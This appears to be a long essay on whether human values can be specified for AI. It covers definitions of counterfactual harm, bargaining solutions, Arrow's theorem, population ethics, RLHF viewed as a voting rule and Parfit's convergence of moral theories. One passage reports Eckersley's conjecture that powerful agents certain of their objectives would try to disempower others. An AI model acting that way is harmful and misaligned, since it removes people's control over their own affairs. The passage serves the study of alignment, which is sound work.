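Richens and colleagues compare each drug with no treatment. The mild drug never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment would. The risky drug kills 20% of patients, and half of those patients would have survived without it.

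Beckers and colleagues compare each drug with all the alternatives and set the default utility to that of being cured. Of the 20% who die after taking the mild drug, the risky drug would have saved 80%, so the mild drug harms 16% of patients. Beckers and colleagues count every death after the risky drug as harm caused by it, even if the disease would have killed the patient anyway. This seems reasonable, since shooting a dying man still harms him.

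Both teams conclude that the mild drug does less harm, but they disagree about whether it ever harms anyone. To get their numbers, both also assume that the effects of the treatments are independent. Nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without a drug, and the survival rates alone are compatible with the risky drug killing anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients who would otherwise have lived.

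Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the expected utility, where λ measures how averse someone is to causing harm. Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, doctors who treat nobody harm nobody, which would make neglect look better than the risky drug. But if survival has utility 1 and death 0, the risky drug scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the rule from Richens and colleagues favours neglect only if λ is greater than 3.

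Beckers and colleagues also imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the definition implies that she did no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a basis for comparison, and that someone who wants to know whether the drug hurt the patient should compare taking it with taking no drug.

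In return, they offer a counterexample in which a soldier is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays where he is, and the second sniper kills the soldier. The officer could not have saved him. But if we imagine a rescue while holding fixed the fact that the first sniper didn't shoot, the soldier survives, so Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that the officer harmed him. Lowering the default utility to that of being dead would avoid this result, but it would also imply that the sniper who killed the soldier didn't harm him.

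This counterexample seems harder to answer than the one about the allergic reaction, because changing the default doesn't help. Usually, people can rescue either definition by choosing a different default. Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage. They would say that a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in much of Europe. But because people can choose different defaults, two people who accept the same definition can still disagree about who harmed whom, whereas a Turing machine has no comparable setting to disagree about.

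The teams did not work independently. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that one of them had attended a talk by Richens, and that this prompted their work. If the teams' definitions had agreed, that would have been fairly weak evidence that the definitions were right.

Researchers have not settled the matter since. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes a hypothetical tuberculosis case in which comparing treatments by how many patients they harm produces a circular ranking. Outcomes range from 1 for death to 6 for a complete cure without side effects.

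| Choice | Outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths of patients, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two thirds do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms will end up prescribing weak antibiotics, which are worse than no treatment by the same test.

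Sawant and Stensrud favour defining a treatment as harmful if it lowers average utility. Comparisons under this definition can't form a circle, because each treatment has one average, but the definition can't distinguish the mild drug from the risky one, since both save 80% of patients. If the default stays the same, Richens and colleagues' rule also avoids circles, because it gives each option a single score. The circle arises when the baseline changes from one comparison to the next.

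Recent papers on AI do not agree on a definition of harm either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures harm against a baseline decision, much as Richens and colleagues do. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows a comparison between any two actions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) adopts no mathematical definition and leaves the designer to specify which events count as harmful. Beckers and colleagues' approach also depends on a definition of when one particular event causes another, and *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reports that a universal definition has been elusive.

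### A fair bargain

Suppose Ann and Ben can both gain from an agreement but have to choose which one. If they can't agree, each gets a utility of 0. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that a good rule for choosing should satisfy four axioms:

- Efficiency: no other possible agreement is better for both of them.
- Symmetry: swapping the labels "Ann" and "Ben" just swaps what they get.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or unit of someone's utility doesn't change the agreement.
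- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing agreements that the rule did not choose doesn't change its choice.

Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four. It chooses the agreement with the highest product of gains, Ann's gain multiplied by Ben's.

In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky kept the first three axioms and replaced the fourth. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) calls their new axiom individual monotonicity. Roughly, if the possible agreements get better for Ben and the most that Ann could hope for stays the same, Ben should not end up with less. The only rule that satisfies their axioms gives Ann and Ben the same fraction of the most each could hope for.

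Nash's rule violates monotonicity. Suppose the best available agreements lie on straight lines from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.75) and from there to (1, 0), with Ann's utility first. Nash's rule picks (0.75, 0.75). Now suppose new agreements become available, so that the best ones lie on a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7). Whatever Ann gets, Ben can now get at least as much as before. But Nash's rule now picks (1, 0.7), so Ben's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7 even though his options improved.

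Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule can be just as awkward. Suppose Ben's utility can reach 1 as long as Ann's is at most 0.5. Beyond that, Ben loses twice what Ann gains, so his utility can be at most 2(1 − u₁), where u₁ is hers. Each could get at most 1, so the rule gives them equal amounts. Solving u₁ = 2(1 − u₁) gives 2/3 each. If every agreement worth more than 2/3 to Ben then becomes unavailable, the rule gives Ann 0.75 and Ben 0.5. Ben gets less because he has lost options that the rule hadn't chosen.

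Two other rules are popular. The utilitarian rule chooses the highest total, although *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that people don't usually count it as a bargaining rule because it can leave someone worse off than no agreement would. The equal-gains rule chooses the largest gain that both people can have equally. In the original version of the example, before Ben loses any options, the four rules give these results:

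| Rule | Agreement | Product of gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0.5, 1) | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Utilitarian | (0.5, 1) | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (2/3, 2/3) | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| Equal gains | (2/3, 2/3) | 0.44 | 1.33 |

Nash's rule agrees with the utilitarian rule, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's agrees with the equal-gains rule, but the two pairs contradict each other. Someone who compared only one pair might have taken the agreement as a sign that both rules were right.

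The agreement within each pair also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Multiplying Ann's utilities by three doesn't change what Nash's or Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule chooses. But the highest total now comes from giving Ann everything and Ben nothing, and the equal-gains rule now chooses the agreement formerly at (1/3, 1), even though Ann could have more without Ben getting less.

### Haggling and Nash's rule

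A more impressive agreement comes from a model with no fairness axioms. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining game, two self-interested people take turns proposing deals. In one version, the talks may collapse after any rejection, leaving both with nothing.

Suppose the chance of collapse is 0.1, the possible agreements are those in the table, and Ann goes first. If Ben refuses her proposal and the talks continue, he can propose (0.495, 1). Ann will accept, because refusing would give her only a 0.9 chance of getting 0.55 in the next round. So refusing gives Ben a 0.9 chance of getting 1, and he will accept any proposal worth at least 0.9 to him. Ann therefore proposes (0.55, 0.9), and Ben accepts. If the chance of collapse is 0.01, she proposes (0.505, 0.99). As the chance shrinks towards zero, her proposal approaches (0.5, 1), which is Nash's solution.

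The reason is quite general. Let s be the chance that the talks continue, (a₁, a₂) Ann's proposal and (b₁, b₂) Ben's. Each of them offers the other just enough to accept, so b₁ = s × a₁ and a₂ = s × b₂. It follows that

a₁ × a₂ = a₁ × s × b₂ = b₁ × b₂.

The two proposals have the same product of gains and lie on either side of the agreement with the highest product. As s approaches 1, both proposals approach that agreement. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) credits this result to a 1986 paper by Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) reports that a model by Frederik Zeuthen and John Harsanyi, in which people make concessions step by step, also leads to Nash's solution.

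The convergence is real, because axioms about a good agreement and a model of selfish haggling lead to the same rule. Economists call the search for such connections the Nash programme. But the results support Nash's rule mainly as a prediction of what self-interested people would settle for. Suppose Ann is poor and Ben is rich, and they have £100 to divide. The first few pounds matter most to Ann, so her utility is the square root of the amount she gets, while Ben's is simply the amount. Nash's rule gives her about £33 and him £67, because she is less willing to risk ending up with nothing and so settles for less. That may be realistic, but it is strange to call a division fair when Ann gets less because she is poor.

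Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives Ann about £38, so both rival rules give the poorer person less than half. Both satisfy scale invariance, an axiom that prevents them from taking into account Ann's greater need for the money. Their agreement therefore can't show whether ignoring her need is a mistake.

Haggling also supports more than one rule. *Bargaining via Weber's law* mentions that Hervé Moulin showed how a different sequence of moves leads to Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution. As with randomness, there is more than one cluster of definitions that agree with each other. If economists can design a game to fit a rule, such a game is weak evidence for the rule. Rubinstein's game is better evidence than most, because people often bargain by taking turns to make offers.

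Steinerberger (2026), in *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem*, asks whether rules with contradictory axioms might still give similar results. He scales utilities so that the most each person could hope for is 1, then measures the largest distance between two rules' solutions in any bargaining problem. Nash's rule and its main rival, Kalai and Smorodinsky's, are relatively close, at most about 0.37 apart. They differ that much in the problem in the table, where Ben gets 1 under Nash's rule and 2/3 under the other, which might still matter to him. The utilitarian rule can be about 0.71 away from both, because it will give nearly everything to one person to raise the total slightly.

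Steinerberger also finds that another rule, based on dividing the set of possible agreements into two equal areas, lies almost exactly between them. He suggests that this makes it more credible to anyone who thinks the truth may lie in the middle. That is true, but a compromise between two rules is more likely to be right only if there is a right answer and it lies between them. He cites some experimental evidence that people prefer a solution closer to Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

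Adding a third person creates a further problem. Suppose Ann and Ben want different restaurants and Cara would be equally happy with either. A coin flip gives Ann and Ben each half the value of their best outcome and gives Cara the full value of hers. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule requires everyone to get the same fraction of their best outcome, so it would reduce Cara's share to half without helping anyone. Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018) note in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* that no rule for three or more people satisfies efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity together.

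### Why counterexamples didn't settle it

Researchers agreed when they had defined the question precisely enough to prove the answer. Nobody disputes the formula that connects base rates with error rates, or the limit of Rubinstein's game. Researchers also tend to agree on cases where their disputes don't affect the answer. If Ann and Ben are dividing something that they value in exactly the same way, efficiency and symmetry alone give each of them half, so the dispute over the fourth axiom makes no difference.

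Counterexamples haven't been as decisive elsewhere as Ackermann's function was against primitive recursion. Northpointe could accept all of ProPublica's numbers and still think ProPublica measured the wrong thing. Someone who defends Nash's rule can admit that Ben loses out when his options improve, and reply that the rival rule makes him lose out in other ways. When people disagree about which measure or axiom matters most, they often disagree about the test cases too.

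Definitions of these values can also be wrong by including too much or too little, whereas Turing's could be wrong only by leaving something out. A definition of harm can fail to count a patient's allergic reaction, or wrongly blame an officer who could have saved no one. Fixing one kind of mistake can easily introduce the other. Comparing outcomes only with what would have happened under a default action clears the officer, but it also clears a doctor who gives a dying patient the mild drug when the risky one would have cured him.

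## Can everything people require of a good outcome be satisfied at once?

A specification of human values that covers many people has to turn conflicting preferences into one answer. Conditions that each look fair can contradict one another, whether they concern error rates, bargaining or the ranking of outcomes for a whole society. No specification can meet contradictory conditions, however many people agree on them.

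### A vote that goes in a circle

Ann, Ben and Cara are choosing what their town should build.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | park | library | pool |
| Ben | library | pool | park |
| Cara | pool | park | library |

Among Ann, Ben and Cara, a majority prefers the park to the library (Ann and Cara), the library to the pool (Ann and Ben), and the pool to the park (Ben and Cara). Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so they don't produce a ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

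The result of voting on two options at a time then depends on the order of the votes. If the first vote is between the park and the library, the park wins and then loses to the pool. If the first vote is between the library and the pool, the library wins and then loses to the park. Whoever chooses the order can get any of the three.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some other method of combining rankings would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists the five conditions that he thought such a method should meet:

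- Any preferences: the method gives a result whatever rankings people happen to have.
- Social ordering: the result ranks all the options, perhaps with ties, and never goes in a circle.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking puts it higher.
- No dictator: there is nobody whose preferences the social ranking always follows, whatever everyone else wants.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the social ranking orders two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third. (Nash's bargaining axiom of the same name is a different condition.)

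Arrow proved that if there are at least three options, no method meets all five conditions.

The proof uses Condorcet's circle. Say that a group prevails on two options if its members get their way when they all agree and everyone else disagrees with them. By unanimity, the whole population prevails. The proof then shows that any group of two or more people that prevails contains a smaller group that also prevails. Suppose Ann and Ben together prevail over Cara, and everyone has the preferences in the table. Ann and Ben both prefer the library to the pool, so the social ranking puts the library above the pool. There are two possibilities for the park:

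- If it ranks above the pool, Ann has prevailed over Ben and Cara, who both prefer the pool.
- If it doesn't, it must rank below the library, so Ben has prevailed over Ann and Cara, who both prefer the park.

Either way, one person has overruled the other two. Independence means that the same person must win whenever people rank those two options this way, whatever they think of the third. A similar argument shows that this person has the same power over every other pair of options, which makes that person a dictator.

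Each condition seems mild on its own, but the theorem depends on combining them. The first condition requires the method to handle preferences like those in the table, and independence turns the result in that case into a general rule.

### Using more information

One way to avoid the conflict is to restrict the preferences that the method has to handle. If people are choosing how much to spend on a park, for example, each may have a favourite amount and like other amounts less the further they are from it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting between an odd number of such people never produces a cycle, and that the median favourite amount wins. But human values concern much more than a single budget, so a complete specification can't assume preferences like these.

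Another way out is to give up independence. Under the Borda count with four candidates, each voter gives 4 points to their first choice, 3 to their second, 2 to their third and 1 to their last. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, D and two voters rank them B, A, C, D. B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom of her list, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although no voter has changed their ranking of A against B. She may well do this dishonestly, to help A win. Jean-Charles de Borda reportedly replied to this criticism that his method was for honest people.

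Arrow's methods also use very little information, because a ranking doesn't show how strong a preference is or who needs help most. Suppose the town could take £1,000 from Ann and give it to Ben. Ann objects and Ben approves, and their rankings are the same whether Ann is rich and Ben is poor or the other way round.

People could give each option a grade, such as "good" or "poor", and rank options by their middle grade. This meets versions of all five conditions. But if Ann's "good" means the same as Ben's "excellent", the grades may contain no more usable information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies. Similarly, Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that knowing everyone's utility function doesn't avoid Arrow's result unless one can also compare one person's utilities with another's. With such comparisons, a method can add up utilities or give priority to the worst off,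 but two specifications that compare people differently may still rank the same options differently.

### When the number of people can change

Even if we could compare people's welfare perfectly, we would still have a problem when choices affect how many people will exist. If we rank populations by total welfare, where a life with welfare above 0 is worth living, a thousand people with excellent lives at a welfare of 100 have a total of 100,000. Two hundred thousand people at a welfare of 1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 200,000, so their population counts as better. This ranking implies that for any population of people with very good lives, there is a better one in which everyone's life is barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

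Ranking by average welfare avoids this, but has a worse problem. Adding a thousand people at a welfare of 90 to the original thousand lowers the average from 100 to 95. Adding one person who suffers horribly, at a welfare of −100, lowers it only to 99.8, so this ranking favours adding the person who suffers.

Arrhenius (2000), in *An impossibility theorem for welfarist axiologies*, proved that any ranking of populations by their members' welfare that meets three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions. He has since proved several similar theorems. A simple one says that no complete ranking meets the following four conditions:

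- Quality: some population of equally well-off people with very good lives is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living.
- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding more people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse.
- Inequality aversion: if some people are well off and enough others are badly off, it would be at least as good for all of them to be equally well off at any level in between.
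- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the other, that population is better.

The following populations show the conflict.

| Population | Number of people | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 |
| B | 1,000, and another 1,000,000 | 101, and 1 for the others |
| C | 1,001,000 | 2 |
| D | 1,001,000 | 3 |

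Suppose A is a population that meets the quality condition, and a life with a welfare of 3 is barely worth living. By dominance addition, B is no worse than A. By inequality aversion, C is at least as good as B. (If a million badly off people aren't enough for this, some larger number will be.) By egalitarian dominance, D is better than C. So D is better than A, but the quality condition requires A to be at least as good as D.

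Many people could independently accept all four conditions, and their agreement would be evidence for each condition taken alone. But the conditions can't all be true if every pair of populations can be ranked and rankings can't go in a circle, so people who also accept those two assumptions are making a mistake somewhere.

### Should a powerful AI have an objective function?

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, the computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued that such theorems are a practical problem. An objective function gives every outcome a number, so it ranks all outcomes and must violate at least one of the conditions. He concluded that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have an objective function. He worried less about Arrow's theorem, because an AI system might be able to compare different people's preferences.

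Learning the function from human feedback doesn't solve the problem. People may judge each step from A to D as the conditions require and still prefer A to D. But any function learned from them will produce a complete ranking, so it must contradict at least one of these judgements.

Eckersley proposes building in uncertainty instead. One version leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, and he proves that it must leave at least two pairs in the circle unranked. If only A and D were unranked, the other three comparisons would still imply that D is better than A.

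The other version gives a probability that one outcome is better than another. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1. At least one condition therefore has a probability of 0.25 or more of being violated. A circle with ten steps would lower this minimum to 0.1, but no finite circle would lower it to 0.

An uncertain system also needs a rule for deciding what to do. Eckersley suggests it could ask a human supervisor unless one action is clearly the most likely to be best, or choose at random among actions that are likely enough to be best. He admits that none of the available rules is ideal. Averaging the possible objective functions wouldn't help because, as with Leila's choice of career, the average would again rank every pair of options.

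Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others if they are certain of those objectives, but that uncertain agents won't unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. This is plausible if uncertainty makes an agent more tolerant. But an uncertain agent might also want power to pursue whatever turns out to be best.

### Giving something up

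Many AI systems never affect how many people will exist. If the number of people is fixed, the steps from A to D can't occur, and ranking by total welfare doesn't lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley replies that the same tensions already arise in ordinary bureaucracies. A system that allocates medical resources, for example, may have to weigh length of life, quality of life and fertility against one another. This is a good reply for a health service, but most delivery robots don't make such trade-offs.

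Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, which removes the need for the quality condition. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, made this less attractive by describing what he calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. One population might have a thousand people at a welfare of 100, while another has a thousand people suffering at −100 and 300,000 with lives barely worth living at 1. The totals are 100,000 and 200,000, so ranking by total welfare favours the population with the suffering. Someone could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and reject this one by giving suffering more weight. But Arrhenius proved another theorem, whose conditions rule out something close to the Very Repugnant Conclusion instead of the Repugnant Conclusion, and those conditions can't all hold either.

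The philosopher Simon Knutsson disputes that population ethics has no satisfactory theory. He points out that Arrhenius's theorems assume some people's happiness can counterbalance other people's suffering, and that not everyone accepts this. Rejecting the assumption avoids the contradiction, but then no number of excellent lives could make up for one person's suffering.

A less drastic response is to accept an incomplete ranking. Parfit imagined a series of populations, each larger than the one before but with slightly lower welfare per person. If every step is an improvement, the series ends in the Repugnant Conclusion. He suggested that each population is only imprecisely as good as the one before. Imprecise equality needn't carry over from one step to the next, so the last population can be worse than the first.

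In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* (2021), Arrhenius thinks this might work if people lose some of the best things in life along the way, such as art or deep friendships. But in another series, people could keep these things and merely suffer more. His 2011 theorem also doesn't assume that all populations can be ranked. It only requires certain populations to be at least as good as certain others. Anyone who calls these incomparable has therefore rejected one of its conditions, though less firmly than someone who ranks them the other way round.

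Eckersley's best argument is that informed people disagree about which condition to reject, so it would be irresponsible for designers to build in one answer. But leaving a comparison open isn't neutral. Someone convinced that A is better than D will object to a machine that treats the question as unsettled, especially if it then chooses at random.

### Harsanyi's two routes to a sum

In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi published two theorems that apply to a fixed number of people. He claimed that they justify utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. Greaves sets out both theorems in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*.

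Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem assumes that each person's preferences and the social ranking satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It also assumes that one lottery is socially at least as good as another if it is at least as good for everyone, and socially better if it is also better for someone. It follows that the social ranking orders lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

Suppose outcome X gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben 0, outcome Y gives Ann 0 and Ben 1, and outcome Z gives each of them 0.5. A coin flip between X and Y has an expected utility of 0.5 for each person, so Ann and Ben are both indifferent between the flip and Z, and the social ranking must treat the flip and Z as equally good. The social utility of the flip is halfway between those of X and Y, so the social utility of Z is too. Z therefore can't be better than both X and Y just because it is more equal.

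If X and Y are equally good, the axioms imply that the coin flip is no better than choosing X. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the flip is fairer, because it gives Ben a chance.

The Impartial Observer Theorem concerns what someone would choose if she had an equal chance of being any member of society. Suppose one policy gives Ann a utility of 10 and Ben a utility of 2, and another gives them 5 each. An observer who maximises expected utility chooses the unequal policy, because its average is 6 rather than 5. Harsanyi thought that this kind of ignorance represents the moral point of view. The philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but he argued that they should make the worst-off person as well off as possible, which here means choosing the equal policy.

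One of the two theorems combines the preferences of actual people and the other uses an imaginary observer, but both assume the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, for individuals and for whoever judges society as a whole. Expected utility is already a weighted sum, so it isn't surprising that both theorems end in one. Rawls kept the observer's ignorance but rejected this way of choosing under risk, and he reached a different answer. The agreement between the theorems shows that the sum doesn't depend on imagining an observer, but it is no reason to accept the axioms they share.

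### Is it a sum of welfare?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that even if both theorems are sound, they don't establish utilitarianism. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility describes which gambles a person prefers, but utilitarians want to add up how well people's lives go.

Suppose Ann and Ben are both cautious, so that each one's utility is the square root of their welfare. Compare a society where Ann's welfare is 9 and Ben's is 1 with one where both are at 4. The utilities add up to 3 + 1 = 4 in the unequal society and 2 + 2 = 4 in the equal one, so the two societies tie if Ann and Ben have equal weight. But total welfare is 10 in the unequal society and only 8 in the equal one, so a utilitarian would say the unequal society is better. Adding up square roots gives extra weight to the worse off, as a rival view called prioritarianism recommends. Harsanyi's theorems are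 compatible with both views unless something else connects utility with welfare.

In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) try to connect von Neumann–Morgenstern utility to welfare. They start with a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by adding up people's welfare, and assume that she can extend this ranking to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that her measure of each person's welfare must then be one of that person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions. Anyone else who meets the conditions must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare, though the weights may differ between people.

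This closes the gap in the proof, but the proof now depends heavily on the assumption about lotteries. In the example with square roots, no such extension exists. Fleurbaey and Mongin think it would be strange for Harsanyi not to apply his own conditions to utilitarianism. Someone who agrees with Sen can still reply that a utilitarian needn't accept those conditions when people are cautious with their own welfare.

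Greaves argues instead that the dispute is mostly about words. Everyone may agree which of two lives goes better, but before decision theory, the word "well-being" may not have been precise enough to settle how much better. She compares this with asking whether a box that is "twice as big" needs a door twice as wide. The answer depends on whether "big" refers to length, area or volume. If "well-being" was imprecise in the same way, Harsanyi was entitled to make it precise by using von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, and a weighted form of utilitarianism then follows.

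This is a reasonable defence of Harsanyi, but it makes the convergence of his two theorems weaker evidence that his specification is right. If "well-being" had no exact meaning before he gave it one, he can't have discovered that meaning through both theorems. People may also still disagree about whether the society with welfare levels of 9 and 1 is better than the one with 4 and 4, whatever they call the numbers.

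### Voting on a chatbot's answers

Some AI developers already have to combine conflicting preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a program learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer, and the developers train a chatbot to get high scores. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) describes this as a form of voting in which the training formula determines the voting rule. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, corresponds to the Borda count.

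Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If people compare every pair equally often, A beats B in 60% of their comparisons, A beats C in 60%, and B beats C in all of them.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

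B gets the highest score, although most people prefer A. Without C in the comparisons, A would win, so the developers can change the result by choosing which answers to include. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that people who understand the rule can also influence the outcome through their labels. For example, if the majority here falsely claimed to prefer C to B, A would get the highest score.

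*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) reports that standard methods often violate majority preferences in this way, but *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that the usual method respects majorities if only one person labels each comparison. These findings are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about who labels what. However, with only one label per comparison, the data can't show how many other people would have disagreed with that label.

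Other training methods correspond to other voting rules. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), Nash learning from human feedback matches maximal lotteries, a rule that assigns probabilities to the options so that no alternative would beat the result in a majority vote. In the example it always chooses A, which 40% of people like least. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* favours representing groups in proportion to their size, which here would mean choosing A about 60% of the time and B about 40%. So the same preferences lead to B, A or a mixture, depending on the training method.

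An and colleagues want developers to choose the rule deliberately, and they work out which axioms several training formulas satisfy. That would be better than choosing a rule by accident, but it can't correct for asking the wrong people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors don't reveal society's preferences. It also cautions that some links between training methods and voting rules have appeared only in preprints.

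*Axiomatic Choice* (2025) proposes using people's views about the axioms, including axioms that voting theory usually leaves out. This could help when people care about how a decision is made as well as about the result. But people who disagree about answers may also disagree about axioms, and then someone has to choose a rule for combining those views too.

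## Does agreement among moral theories, ethics charters and AI models count?

Disagreement about values may be shallower than it looks. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that three rival moral theories agree about which acts are wrong. Reviewers have found the same few principles in ethics charters from many countries, and researchers have found that AI models from competing companies make similar choices. Such agreement would be good evidence that a specification is right if it extended to particular cases and the parties had reached it independently.

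### Three theories on one mountain

Parfit compared three theories in his book *On What Matters* (2011):

- Kantian ethics, in the form he discussed, tells people to act only on policies that they could will everyone to act on.
- Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon developed, counts an act as wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject.
- Rule consequentialism counts an act as wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best results if everyone accepted them.

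McNaughton and Rawling explain in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles* that Parfit pictured the theories as climbers taking different routes up the same mountain and meeting at the top. He took their agreement as encouraging evidence that he was on the right track.

Parfit first fixed a flaw in Kant's test. An egoist whose only policy is to do whatever is best for himself might save a drowning child in the hope of a reward. He couldn't rationally will everyone to be an egoist, so by Kant's test he acts wrongly in saving the child. Parfit concluded that the test should apply to principles instead of personal policies. On his version, everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.

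Suppose there is only enough medicine to save either Ann or five strangers. Parfit's argument from this revised test to rule consequentialism then runs as follows:

- Saving the five has the best result, so everyone has an impartial reason to choose a principle that requires it.
- Ann has a strong personal reason to choose a principle that would save her. But this doesn't decisively outweigh the impartial reason, so she could rationally choose either principle.
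- The five couldn't rationally choose a principle that saves Ann, because it is worse for them and worse overall.
- So the principle with the best result is the only one that everyone could rationally choose.

Parfit thought contractualism gives the same answer, because the five have a stronger objection to a principle that saves Ann than she has to one that saves them. Times Higher Education's review of the book, *On What Matters, Volumes I and II*, quotes his formula combining all three theories, which he called the Triple Theory. On this theory, an act is wrong just when it is forbidden by principles that would make things go best, that are the only ones everyone could will, and that nobody could reasonably reject.

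The weakest step is the claim about Ann. Someone might think she has decisive reason to choose the principle that saves her life, or that a mother has decisive reason to choose one that saves her child. If that is right, there is no principle that everyone could rationally choose. The revised Kantian test then gives no answer, while rule consequentialism still requires saving the five.

A common objection is that Parfit revised the theories until they agreed. Scanlon's contractualism had allowed people to object to a principle only on their own behalf, without adding their complaints together. On that version, Ann's complaint is as strong as any one stranger's, because each of them would die. Parfit urged Scanlon to drop this restriction, which would bring contractualism much closer to a theory that adds up everyone's benefits. Scanlon was not persuaded that the theories converge, and replied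 in the same book with an essay called "How I Am Not a Kantian".

This objection doesn't show that any particular revision was a mistake. The case of the egoist who saves a child is a good reason to revise Kant's test, whether or not the revised test agrees with other theories. But one person made all the revisions and hoped that the theories would agree, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the agreement between Church and Turing was. It would be stronger evidence if Kantians and contractualists who had no interest in convergence had revised their theories in the same ways.

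Rule consequentialists also disagree about the best version of their theory. A rule against all violence would end violence if everyone accepted it, but if only nine people in ten did, they would be defenceless against the tenth. Some rule consequentialists therefore judge a rule by its effects at many levels of acceptance, but Parfit's Kantian test covers only what would happen if everyone accepted it. The Triple Theory doesn't include act consequentialism, the view that people should do whatever has the best result in the case at hand.

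Even people who accept the Triple Theory may disagree about cases, because the theory doesn't specify which results are best. Someone who prefers a thousand excellent lives to a million barely worth living will reach different principles from someone with the opposite preference.

Parfit's argument still has some force against sceptics who argue that there is no moral truth because moral theories conflict. If the best versions of the theories agree, there is less conflict to explain. This would remove an objection to moral truth, but it would not show that the agreed verdicts are true.

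### The same words in 84 charters

In the late 2010s many companies, governments and professional bodies published ethics charters for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) studied whether a global agreement was emerging. They found 84 documents by searching the web, checking existing lists of guidelines and following up references, and recorded which principles each document contained.

Five principles appeared in more than half of the 84 documents: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). None appeared in all of them. Jobin and colleagues also found substantial disagreement about what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to put them into practice. On justice, for example, some charters focus on preventing discrimination, while others emphasise the effect of AI on jobs or people's right to challenge a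 decision. Charters also differ on whether developers or whole institutions are responsible for harm.

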